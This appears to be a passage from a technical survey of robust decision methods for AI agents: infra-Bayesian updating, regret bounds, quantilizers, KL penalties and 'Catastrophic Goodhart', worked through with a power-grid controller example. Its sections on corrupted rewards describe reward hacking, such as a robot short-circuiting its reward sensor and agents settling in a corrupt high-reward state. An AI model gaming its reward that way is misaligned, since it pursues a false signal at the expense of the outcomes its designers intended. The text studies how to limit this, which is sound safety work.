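A designer could also combine the two. One hypothesis, with probability w, would contain only M1, and the other would contain M1, M2 and all their mixtures. Plan D is then worth 20w − 10(1 − w), and plan E is worth 12w + 11(1 − w). D is better if w is above about 72 percent, the same threshold as for a designer who simply averages M1 and M2. With infra-Bayesianism, the designer still has to choose probabilities, but can decide which questions to assign them to and which to leave open.

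### An update that keeps to the plan

An agent can abandon its own best plan if it updates a credal set in the obvious way, by conditioning each member on the observation with Bayes' rule and then applying maximin again. This can happen even when the agent has learned nothing about which model is true.

Suppose that tomorrow will be cool or hot, with probability 1/2 each, and that the controller doesn't know whether households are sensitive to prices. On a cool day the controller has nothing to decide, but price-sensitive households cause trouble by rushing to use cheap power. On a hot day it can either raise prices, which helps only if households are price-sensitive, or buy power from a neighbouring region.

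| Households | Cool day | Hot day, raise prices | Hot day, buy power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Insensitive | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Before the weather is known, a plan to raise prices on a hot day is worth 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 8 = 4 with sensitive households and 0.5 · 12 + 0.5 · 0 = 6 with insensitive ones. Its lower expectation is 4. A plan to buy power is worth 1.5 or 7.5, so its lower expectation is 1.5. Maximin therefore selects the plan to raise prices.

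Now the day turns out hot. Both models gave this the same probability, so conditioning does not favour either of them. But the agent compares only the last two columns, where the worst case is 0 for raising prices and 3 for buying power. It therefore buys power, following a policy it had valued at 1.5 instead of one it had valued at 4. The original plan was a hedge, because raising prices fails only if households are insensitive, and in that case cool days go very well. Plain conditioning ignores the cool-day outcomes that justified the plan.

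The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of the value of branches that observations have ruled out. Each member of the set is represented by a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, which together give a return f the value λ · E_μ(f) + b. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. After each observation, the agent multiplies λ by the probability that μ gave to that observation. It also adds to b the expected value of the branches that the observation ruled out, weighted by their probability.

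On the hot day, λ becomes 0.5 for both models. The offset is 0 for sensitive households and 0.5 · 12 = 6 for insensitive ones. Raising prices is now worth the smaller of 0 + 0.5 · 8 and 6 + 0.5 · 0, which is 4. Buying power is worth the smaller of 1.5 and 7.5, which is 1.5. These values are the same as before, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling, which corresponds to making probabilities add up to one, leaves the ranking unchanged.

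The scale also weights each model by the probability it gave to what was observed, as Bayes' rule does. If one model gave the hot day a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the choice of action now affects the total fifty times as much under the first model as under the second. When every set has one member, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent can't revise its beliefs without reference to its goals, because the offset depends on the utility function and on what the agent would have done in the excluded branches. Kosoy notes that an agent could avoid updating by fixing its entire policy in advance, but a long-running controller would have far too many situations to plan for. The best reason for an agent that knows the day is hot to care about a cool day that did not happen is that the guarantee was calculated at the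 start for the whole policy, and holds only if the agent follows that policy. An agent that re-plans by plain conditioning loses the guarantee that justified maximin.

### What the regret bounds promise

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that makes T decisions in a row. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. In every round the agent chooses an action, nature picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows, and the agent sees the outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Nature may be hostile and may take everything that has happened so far into account. The agent's regret is

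T · [ max over a of min over m in M(a) of E_m(r) ] − (expected total reward).

Regret here is how much less the agent earns than it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis but not nature's choices. Research on hostile environments more often compares the agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that benchmark because regret measured against it must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust decision processes.

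Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague one and a precise one may both fit the same world. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis it considers gets, on average, at least roughly the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. A vague true hypothesis therefore does no harm if a more useful one is also true.

Appel and Kosoy prove that, for a version of the problem with linear structure, regret over T rounds can be kept to growing about as fast as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They prove a similar rate for robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

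Part of their method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who gains wealth if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions stray outside the hypothesis's set. The total wealth can't grow, so the predictions can't stray for long. But a prediction can be compatible with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. To correct such errors, Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

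Their algorithm is too slow for practical use. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first learner for a linear case that achieves the √T rate in polynomial time. The learner starts with a narrow guess at the outcomes nature can produce and picks the action with the best worst case under that guess. If the average outcome falls too far outside the guess, the learner widens it, which happens only about log T times. The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but plans for the worst case within that hypothesis.

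In the small tractable case, the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (the shape of a set of probability distributions), or the actions form a general polytope, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast algorithm almost certainly does not exist. Finding the best action is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their bound from T^(2/3) to √T, and that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix from their notes. The result dates from October 2026 and is worth checking independently before anyone relies on it.

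All these guarantees require the true world to fit inside some hypothesis. This condition is much weaker than realizability, because the hypothesis can leave most of the world open. A designer could always satisfy it with a hypothesis that allows everything, but the guaranteed value would then usually be too low to be useful. A useful guarantee needs a hypothesis that restricts the world, and the restriction may be false. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that hypotheses precise enough for running a power grid well will be much easier to get right than a full model.

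The bounds also assume that mistakes are recoverable. Under the true hypothesis, the agent faces the same sets of outcomes in every round or starts afresh in every episode, so no early mistake can reduce what it could guarantee itself later. The optimistic learner discovers bad outcomes by experiencing them, which is acceptable for a controller that can lose a little money while it learns, but not for one whose first mistake might destroy the grid.

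### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they present as the first working agent of this kind. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. A credal set has infinitely many members, but only its corners can determine a lower expectation, and the update never creates new corners. The program therefore stores a short list of corners, each with its scale and offset. When the team tested the agent on sets with a single member, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

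One test used a slot machine with two arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change arbitrarily at every step, so past payouts gave no information about the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4, and would have kept doing so even if the first had paid more for a long time. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst case, but each started out certain of one pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

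The trap bandit is more informative. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, neither arm is a trap. In a risky world, the better arm is a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm is better but assigned no probabilities to "safe" and "risky". The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. The greedy Bayesian agents always pulled the arm with the higher expected value.

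| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.60 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.040 | 9.60 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, wrong prior | 0.650 | 609.60 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.60 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.015 | 0.40 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did better than a Bayesian whose prior treated risky worlds as rare, but no better than a Bayesian with the right prior. The Bayesian with the wrong prior kept pulling the higher-reward arm, and a run without disasters gave it little reason to stop. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior, barely helped, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

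In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution greatly reduced its reward. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the median regret of 39.60 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap.

Compared with a Bayesian agent whose prior treats risky worlds as rare, the infra-Bayesian agent does about 600 better in a risky world and about 39 worse in a safe one. If we treat these medians as averages, its caution is worthwhile when more than roughly 6 percent of worlds are risky. This threshold depends on the size of the catastrophic loss, and a designer who could estimate the share of risky worlds that well could instead give a Bayesian agent a suitable prior.

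The infra-Bayesian agent and the misinformed Bayesian both had the trap among their hypotheses from the beginning, and the misinformed Bayesian gave it a probability of 1 percent. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of not relying on a bad probability for a danger the designer has already thought of. Aryal and colleagues present their work as a step towards agents that cope with misspecified models, but this test contains no danger that the agent's hypotheses leave out.

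Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. They measure regret against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world, so this result doesn't contradict the √T bounds. In a safe world, the cautious agent earns about 0.3 per pull when it could earn 0.7. But 0.3 is all it could guarantee under a hypothesis that includes both safe and risky worlds, so by Appel and Kosoy's measure it has almost no regret. An agent with a low regret bound can therefore still perform much worse than it could have if its hypothesis is too broad.

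### Does the agent fear everything?

Critics say that remote dangers would paralyse an agent that took worst-case reasoning seriously. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, and a meteor might hit the power station, but nobody should plan the day around either. A single far-fetched model in a credal set can have this effect, as the shutdown worth −50 did when it switched maximin back to plan A.

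Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent applies maximin only within each hypothesis and has a prior over the hypotheses. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. If a coin has an unknown but fixed bias, the agent can learn the bias and bet with confidence. If an adversary can change the bias before every flip, past flips don't help predict the next one, and assuming the worst is reasonable.

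The grid example supports the reply. Suppose the shutdown model is a separate hypothesis with probability ε, while M1 and M2 remain together in the other. Plan A is worth 4 under both hypotheses. Plan E is worth 11(1 − ε) − 50ε, which is more than 4 when ε is below about 11 percent. A danger that no action can affect does not influence the choice of plan, whatever its probability, because it changes every plan's value by the same amount.

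However, the reply gives the remote danger a probability, so it has the usual weaknesses of probabilities that nobody can check. If ε is one in a thousand, a threatened loss of about 7,000 is enough to make the agent abandon plan E. Ordinary expected-utility maximization has the same difficulty with small chances of enormous losses, and in both theories the simplest protection is to limit the size of utilities.

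An agent can also learn about some dangers only by suffering them. In the trap bandit, it can discover that its world is risky only by pulling the arm that may lose it 1,000. Whether it does so depends on how the designer grouped the hypotheses. If safe and risky worlds belong to one set, the agent avoids this higher-reward arm indefinitely. If they are separate hypotheses and the risky one has a low enough prior, the agent pulls the arm.

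## Soft selection from a trusted distribution of actions

Maximin and infra-Bayesian planning rate an action only by what the models predict, so either can choose an action that nobody has tried. A quantilizer instead samples from the highest-rated actions in a trusted base distribution. Jessica Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers holds even if nobody knows what the estimated values leave out.

### The algorithm and its bound

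A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, an estimated value U(a) for every action a, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U and works down from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, only part of its probability counts. The quantilizer then draws at random from this top slice, using the base probabilities divided by q:

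Q(a) = γ(a) / q for actions in the slice, and 0 for the rest.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions the base distribution allows.

Suppose the grid controller uses q = 0.2 and averages the two models, with a weight of 0.8 on M1. D, E and C then have the three highest estimates, and their base probabilities add up to exactly 0.2.

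| Plan | Estimated value | Base probability | Quantilizer | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 14 | 0.04 | 0.20 | −10 |
| E | 11.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −100 |
| C | 7.8 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 7 |
| B | 5.8 | 0.30 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |

The expected true value is 0.20 · (−10) + 0.05 · (−100) + 0.75 · 7 = −1.75.

No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was, so the density ratio Q(a)/γ(a) never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that the estimates leave out, provided it is never negative. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

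Σ Q(a) · c(a) = Σ [ Q(a)/γ(a) ] · γ(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

The last sum is the expected cost of the base distribution. As MIRI reports, choosing from the top 10 percent therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use U, so the bound holds however wrong the estimates are. The only assumption about the world is that the base distribution has a low expected cost, and no credal set is needed.

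On the grid, the quantilizer makes the unknown failure of plan E five times as likely as it is under the operators' choices, and no estimate of E could have made it likelier. Maximin chooses E every time and loses 100. The quantilizer does better, at −1.75, but imitating the operators would have earned 3.15. The bound limits the damage from bad estimates but doesn't guarantee an improvement over imitation.

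The limit on a quantilizer's expected cost depends on costs never being negative. Suppose two rare actions each have a base probability of 1 percent, one with a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other with a hidden benefit of 1,000. The two cancel out, so the operators' average looks harmless. But a quantilizer with q = 0.2 that ranks the harmful action in the top slice and the helpful one below it has an expected cost of 50. According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, imitation is the only rule with any guaranteed minimum if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions. If hidden losses can't exceed a known amount but hidden gains can be any size, even a plain maximizer has a guaranteed minimum, and there is little reason to quantilize.

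### Why a quantilizer is optimal

Taylor also proved that no policy with the same limit on its density ratio has a higher expected U. Under that limit, each action a can have a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Expected U is therefore highest when the highest-scoring action gets its maximum probability, then the next-highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

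A designer may know only that the hidden cost averages k under the base distribution. If a policy makes some action t times more likely than the base distribution does, the entire cost might lie on that action, and the policy's expected cost would then be t · k. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q for any cost function, the designer must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q, and a quantilizer is the best policy that does so. This argument is itself a form of worst-case reasoning, since it considers the worst possible cost function. Another forum post, *explained simply quantilizers*, calls this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because common training methods for language models already keep a policy close to a trusted one.

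Some similar rules have no such bound. For example, a controller could penalize unusual actions by adding the natural logarithm of each action's base probability to its estimated value, then take the action with the highest total. D scores 10.8 and E comes next with 7.2, so the controller chooses D every time, 25 times as often as the operators do. *When to use quantilization* warns that the single action chosen by such a rule may carry an unlimited hidden loss.

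A simpler method approximates quantilizing and keeps the bound. The controller draws N actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest estimate. The chance that a particular action appears among the N draws is at most N times its base probability, so N takes the place of 1/q. With five draws from the operators' plans, the controller would choose E about 4.2 percent of the time. The method requires only a way to sample from the base distribution and score the samples, but a very small q requires many draws. For q = 0.000001, it takes a million.

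### Choosing the base distribution

The natural source for the base distribution is a record of what people do. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximizer, since it selects high-scoring actions from among those people tend to take. Suppose an AI system must reduce deaths from cancer and its scoring ignores other diseases. A plan that makes people die of something else first would score well, but doctors would almost never propose it. If the plan's base probability is one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses it with a probability of at most five in a billion.

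The limit on density ratios also answers an objection to satisficing. An agent looking for a merely acceptable plan might build a maximizer, since that could be an easy way to get acceptable results. But a quantilizer will rarely delegate to a maximizer if the people it imitates rarely do, because the limit covers delegation like any other action.

The protection depends on people having accounted for what matters, either in the scores or in their own behaviour. *When to use quantilization* argues that a designer may forget to penalize some failures but shouldn't forget the ones that demonstrators often commit. This seems reasonable for running a grid, where operators avoid many dangers they would never think to write down. It is less convincing for tasks with large delayed effects, because the demonstrators may cause harm that nobody has noticed.

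A base distribution can also be too broad. If it gave equal probability to every sequence of switch settings, most of its plans would cause outages, so its expected cost would already be enormous before the bound multiplied it. A distribution that is too narrow is safer but leaves the quantilizer few actions to choose from, since it never takes an action with a base probability of zero.

A generative model trained on human behaviour can supply many more plans than the record contains, although a learned distribution may be wrong in new situations. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether filtering such a model's outputs is worthwhile, because the filtered model is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful than the original, and the extra sampling takes a lot of compute. This objection is too strong for tasks where good plans are fairly common and the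 hidden cost is small. But it fits the grid example, where a smaller q only makes the controller worse until plan E drops out of the slice.

### Setting q

If the estimates are never too low, then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

Σ Q(a) · U(a) − k/q,

where k is now the average amount by which the estimates exceed the truth under the base distribution. Reducing q raises the first term, because the controller becomes more selective, but it also raises the possible loss. On the grid, k is about 2.44.

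| q | Chance of E | Estimated value | Guaranteed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.59 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 7.18 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 9.24 | −2.95 | −1.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 13.56 | −35.20 | −28.00 |

Here the designer should let the controller imitate the operators. Setting q = 0.2 would give the best guarantee only if k were between about 0.29 and 0.69. The best choice is q = 0.5 for k between 0.69 and 1.59, and q = 1 for k above 1.59.

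In general, imitation is best if the scores hardly differ between actions, because selection adds risk for little gain. If k is zero, the designer can safely maximize within the actions that the base distribution allows. Quantilizing with an intermediate q is useful when fairly common actions score much better than the average action. *When to use quantilization* notes that letting q approach zero is almost never right if k is positive, because the estimated value would have to grow faster than 1/q to make up for the possible loss.

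The designer can estimate k from past operation by comparing what the models predicted for the operators' plans with what happened. But k may depend on rare events that the record doesn't include. On the grid, plan E accounts for almost half of k, but a 100-day record has a 37 percent chance of not including it. From a typical record without E, the designer would estimate k at about 1.3, which suggests q = 0.5.

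A designer can instead work back from a limit on accidents. Suppose a grid is allowed at most one serious accident in 10,000 days on average. With q = 0.1, the operators' own accident rate must be below one in 100,000 days. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from records alone would take about 300,000 accident-free days, or more than 800 years for a single grid. Records from many grids and engineering analysis would help, but the available evidence about the base distribution will often limit how selective a quantilizer can be.

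### One decision or many

The bound weakens quickly if a controller quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.2, each step can become up to five times as likely, so a sequence of five steps can become up to 5^5 = 3,125 times as likely. Suppose a dangerous sequence consists of five switching operations, and the operators choose each one independently 10 percent of the time. They carry out the whole sequence once in 100,000 attempts. If each operation falls in the top fifth at its step, the quantilizer chooses it half the time and completes the sequence in about 3 percent of attempts.

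Quantilizing whole five-step plans at q = 0.2 would keep the chance of this sequence at or below five in 100,000. The designer could instead quantilize each step separately with a higher q, but limiting the overall increase in probability to a factor of five would require a q of about 0.72 per step, which leaves the controller very little freedom to select.

The factor of 3,125 applies only to some kinds of harm. If each day's harm depends only on that day's plan, and the operators' choices on one day don't affect the next, the expected total is at most five times what it would be under the base distribution, however many days there are. The total can exceed that bound when harm builds up through a combination of steps, or when early actions make later ones worse.

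Quantilizing a whole policy gives up most of the benefit of selection over a long period. Suppose the daily values of the operators' plans vary independently and follow a normal distribution. A controller that selects from the top fifth each day gains about 1.4 standard deviations per day, but one that selects from the top fifth of whole years gains only about 0.07 standard deviations per day, because good and bad days largely cancel out within each year. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A reasonable approach is to quantilize over the longest stretch in which actions can combine to cause harm, and to have people check the state of the system before the next stretch begins.

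### Quantilizing when rewards are wrong

Quantilizing can work without human examples if bad options are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that learn from a reward signal that is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot gets the highest possible reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one.

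If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is false and the reading for baking cakes is true, or the reverse. The main positive result therefore assumes that at most b of the N states are corrupt. It also assumes that there are no traps, that the agent can stay in any state, and that rewards are plentiful. Plentiful means that for every threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more.

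The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify. In the worst case b of them are corrupt and worth nothing, so the expected true reward per step is at least

δ · ( 1 − b / ((1 − δ)N) ).

This bound is highest when δ = 1 − √(b/N), where it equals (1 − √(b/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent gets a true reward of at least about 0.94 per step. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learner may get almost none, and so may a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

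The assumptions are demanding. An agent that must visit every state cannot avoid irreversible disasters, and Everitt and colleagues concede that being able to stay put is unusual outside toy problems. They also explain that sampling from high-scoring policies isn't enough, because most of those policies may get their reward from one corrupt state if there are many ways to reach it. Their general version therefore samples among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. It has a weaker bound and would need too much data and computation for practical use.

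A softmax policy chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values, while an ε-greedy policy usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one. If one action leads to a good state and hundreds of others lead to the same corrupt state, both policies will nearly always end up in the corrupt one. An agent that samples between the two states instead reaches the good one half the time. But a quantilizer that gave every action equal base probability would do no better than softmax, so the quantilizer's advantage here comes from choosing sensibly what to sample.

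Everitt and colleagues tested their agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and each empty tile had a reward of 0.1. They compared their agent mainly with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps and recorded its average true reward.

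| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did far better than the other agents when there were several goal tiles, although its results varied a lot between runs, as one would expect from an agent that picks one tile and stays there. The formula recommends δ = 0.8 for this grid, but with a single goal tile that setting did worst of the three settings. The theorem doesn't apply in that case because the environment doesn't meet its assumption of plentiful rewards. But choosing between the goal tile and the corrupt tile with equal probability would have averaged about 0.45, so the program doesn't seem to have behaved quite like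 the agent in the theory.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually keep a policy near its starting point with a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the outputs, and the system maximizes

Σ π(a) · U(a) − β · KL(π‖γ).

Here KL(π‖γ) is the average logarithm of the new policy's density ratio, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β).

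KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the density ratio for one action is large. With β = 4 on the grid, this policy chooses D about 25 percent of the time and E about 4 percent. Its KL divergence is only 0.36, compared with 1.61 for the quantilizer with q = 0.2. But it makes D 6.4 times as likely as the operators do, while the quantilizer makes no action more than five times as likely. With β = 2, the chance of D rises to about 68 percent, 17 times the base probability.

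*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the estimated value as the sum of the true value and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that if the estimates are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average estimate with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the error causes the heavy tail and the true value is light-tailed, the true value of these policies ends up no better than that of the base policy.

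The proof increases the probability of estimates above t to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average estimate by at least about c, because each of those estimates is larger than t. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the base policy, and let c = 10.

| Level t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL divergence | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 0.15 | 10 million |
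| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.0003 | 10 trillion |

The policy gets the same benefit from ever rarer errors, and its KL divergence goes to zero while its density ratio grows without limit.

A quantilizer can follow these policies only up to a point, because its density ratio to the base policy never exceeds 1/q. The average error under the base policy is 1.5, so with q = 0.2 it can't exceed 7.5 under the quantilizer. Even with a heavy tail, Taylor's bound is finite if the expected cost under the base distribution is finite, and infinite otherwise.

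However, when errors are heavy-tailed, a quantilizer can end up no better than its base distribution. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a rule that draws from the base distribution but keeps only actions whose estimated value exceeds a threshold, which is a quantilizer with q equal to the base probability of passing the threshold. They assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error also has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because the actions that pass are increasingly ones with extreme errors and ordinary true value. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

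It also matters whether the errors are independent of the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the estimates are unbiased and light-tailed, but only actions of ordinary quality have errors. These errors vary more than the true values do, so the highest estimates belong to ordinary actions that are overestimated, and even extreme selection gains little.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although random text gave an ambiguous result for the larger model. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score unusually high. If 1 percent of answers had been the best text they found, the average score would have risen by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are mildly reassuring about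 those two models, but both are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that in many cases the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. A designer can rule out this failure by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but the reward will then be wrong in a different way if real gains and losses are unlimited. For example, a trading system would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if both received the minimum reward.

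### Signs of an unsafe base distribution or too small a q

If the base distribution is unsafe, a controller that merely imitates it will cause harm. A designer can therefore begin with q = 1, or study the operators' past results, and look for accidents and near misses. If these are already too frequent, no choice of q will help. Rare harm is harder to find this way, but selection will make it more common only through plans in the top slice, which experts can examine before the controller uses any of them. On the grid, D and E make up 5 percent of the operators' choices but 25 percent of the quantilizer's, so an engineer should ask why the operators so seldom use plans that score so well.

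If q is too small, results fall further below the estimates as the designer reduces it. On the grid, the average shortfall is 2.4 at q = 1, 4.9 at q = 0.5 and 11.0 at q = 0.2. Lowering q in stages would reveal most of the problem with D quickly, because at q = 0.2 the controller loses 10 points on one day in five. The problem with E could stay hidden longer, because there is a 49 percent chance that the controller won't choose E in the first two weeks.

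## When soft selection is equivalent to worst-case planning

A worst-case planner selects a quantilizer when its set of possible worlds contains every way in which actions could turn out worse than estimated while the base distribution remains safe on average. Maximin over this set also determines the best value of q.

### A budget for hidden costs

Suppose that action a has an estimated value U(a) and a true value U(a) − c(a). The designer doesn't know the hidden cost c(a), but assumes that it is never negative and that its average under the base distribution γ is at most ε:

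Σ γ(a) · c(a) ≤ ε.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, frames the designer's problem as a maximin problem of this kind. The designer seeks the policy with the highest guaranteed value across all the possibilities that good demonstrations don't rule out.

Imagine an opponent who chooses c to make a policy π as costly as possible. The product γ(a) · c(a) is the part of the budget ε that the opponent spends on action a. As in the argument for why a quantilizer is optimal, the opponent does best by spending the whole budget on the action with the largest density ratio. If R(π) is that ratio, the worst expected cost is ε · R(π), and the worst-case value of the policy is

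W(π) = Σ π(a) · U(a) − ε · R(π).

If the policy might take an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, R(π) is infinite, because the budget doesn't limit that action's cost.

Now consider all policies whose largest density ratio is at most 1/q. By Taylor's theorem, the one with the highest estimated value is a quantilizer. Whatever the largest ratio of the maximin policy is, a quantilizer with the same limit does at least as well, so the designer only has to choose q:

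maximize U(q) − ε/q,

where U(q) is the expected estimated value of the quantilizer. This is the guaranteed value from the earlier discussion of how to set q, with ε in place of k. Maximin now gives a reason for maximizing it.

The benefit comes from hedging, as it did with Ellsberg's urn. Take M2's values as the estimates for the five grid plans. Under both models, each plan is worth at least its M2 value, so these values are also the plans' lower expectations. With ε = 1.11, the opponent could make plan A worse by up to 1.11/0.50 = 2.22, or plan E by up to 1.11/0.01 = 111, but not both. The best single plan is A, which guarantees 4 − 2.22 = 1.78. A quantilizer guarantees about 3.70, because it picks at random from several plans and the opponent must act without knowing which one it will draw.

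Factoring the set by action removes this advantage, as it does in robust planning over several steps, because the opponent could then spend the full budget on every plan at once. No mixture could guarantee more than 1.78, and maximin would choose plan A. The equivalence with quantilizing holds only if the hidden costs of different actions share one budget.

### How trust in the base distribution determines q

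The quantilizer ranks the plans by M2's values in the order E, C, B, A, D. Each value of q below is the point at which its slice fully includes one more plan.

| q | Plans in the slice | Estimated value | Guarantee if ε = 0.1 | Guarantee if ε = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | E | 11.00 | 1.00 | −100.00 |
| 0.16 | E, C | 7.25 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| 0.46 | E, C, B | 5.78 | 5.57 | 3.37 |
| 0.96 | E, C, B, A | 4.85 | 4.75 | 3.70 |
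| 1 | all | 4.26 | 4.16 | 3.15 |

The best q is 0.16 for ε = 0.1 and 0.96 for ε = 1.11. The guarantee equals (S − ε)/q, where S is the sum of γ(a) · U(a) over the slice. Adding the next action raises the guarantee exactly when that action's estimate is higher than the current guarantee. The designer can therefore find the best q without a search, by adding actions until the next estimate falls below the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee after adding C is 6.63, so the designer leaves out B, whose estimate is 5. With ε = 1.11, the designer adds even A, because its estimate of 4 is still above the guarantee.

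The second figure for ε is the correct one for this grid, since E's true value is 111 less than M2 predicts and the operators choose E one time in a hundred. In the true world, the quantilizer with q = 0.96 earns 3.70, exactly its guarantee, while imitation earns 3.15. All of the gain comes from leaving out plan D, which M2 correctly predicts will do badly. The calculation in the previous section favored imitation because it used averaged estimates, which ranked D first.

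Less trust in the base distribution means a larger ε, which calls for a larger q and so closer imitation, even though people usually move away from something they distrust. This is because ε is the designer's only limit on hidden harm, and selection can multiply that harm by up to 1/q. Reducing q from 0.96 to 0.16 raises the possible hidden loss by about 5.2 times ε. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss grows by about 0.5, which is much less than the gain of 2.4 in estimated value. If ε is 1.11, it grows by about 5.8, which is more than the gain.

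In the grid example, q = 0.16 is best for ε between 0.04 and 0.36, q = 0.46 is best up to 0.82, and q = 0.96 is best up to 14.26, after which imitation is best. Once ε exceeds 4.66, however, no choice of q guarantees a positive value, so if the designer can leave the controller off for a known value of zero, that is the maximin choice. A designer who distrusts the base distribution that much has reason to find a better one or not to act, but no added reason to optimize harder.

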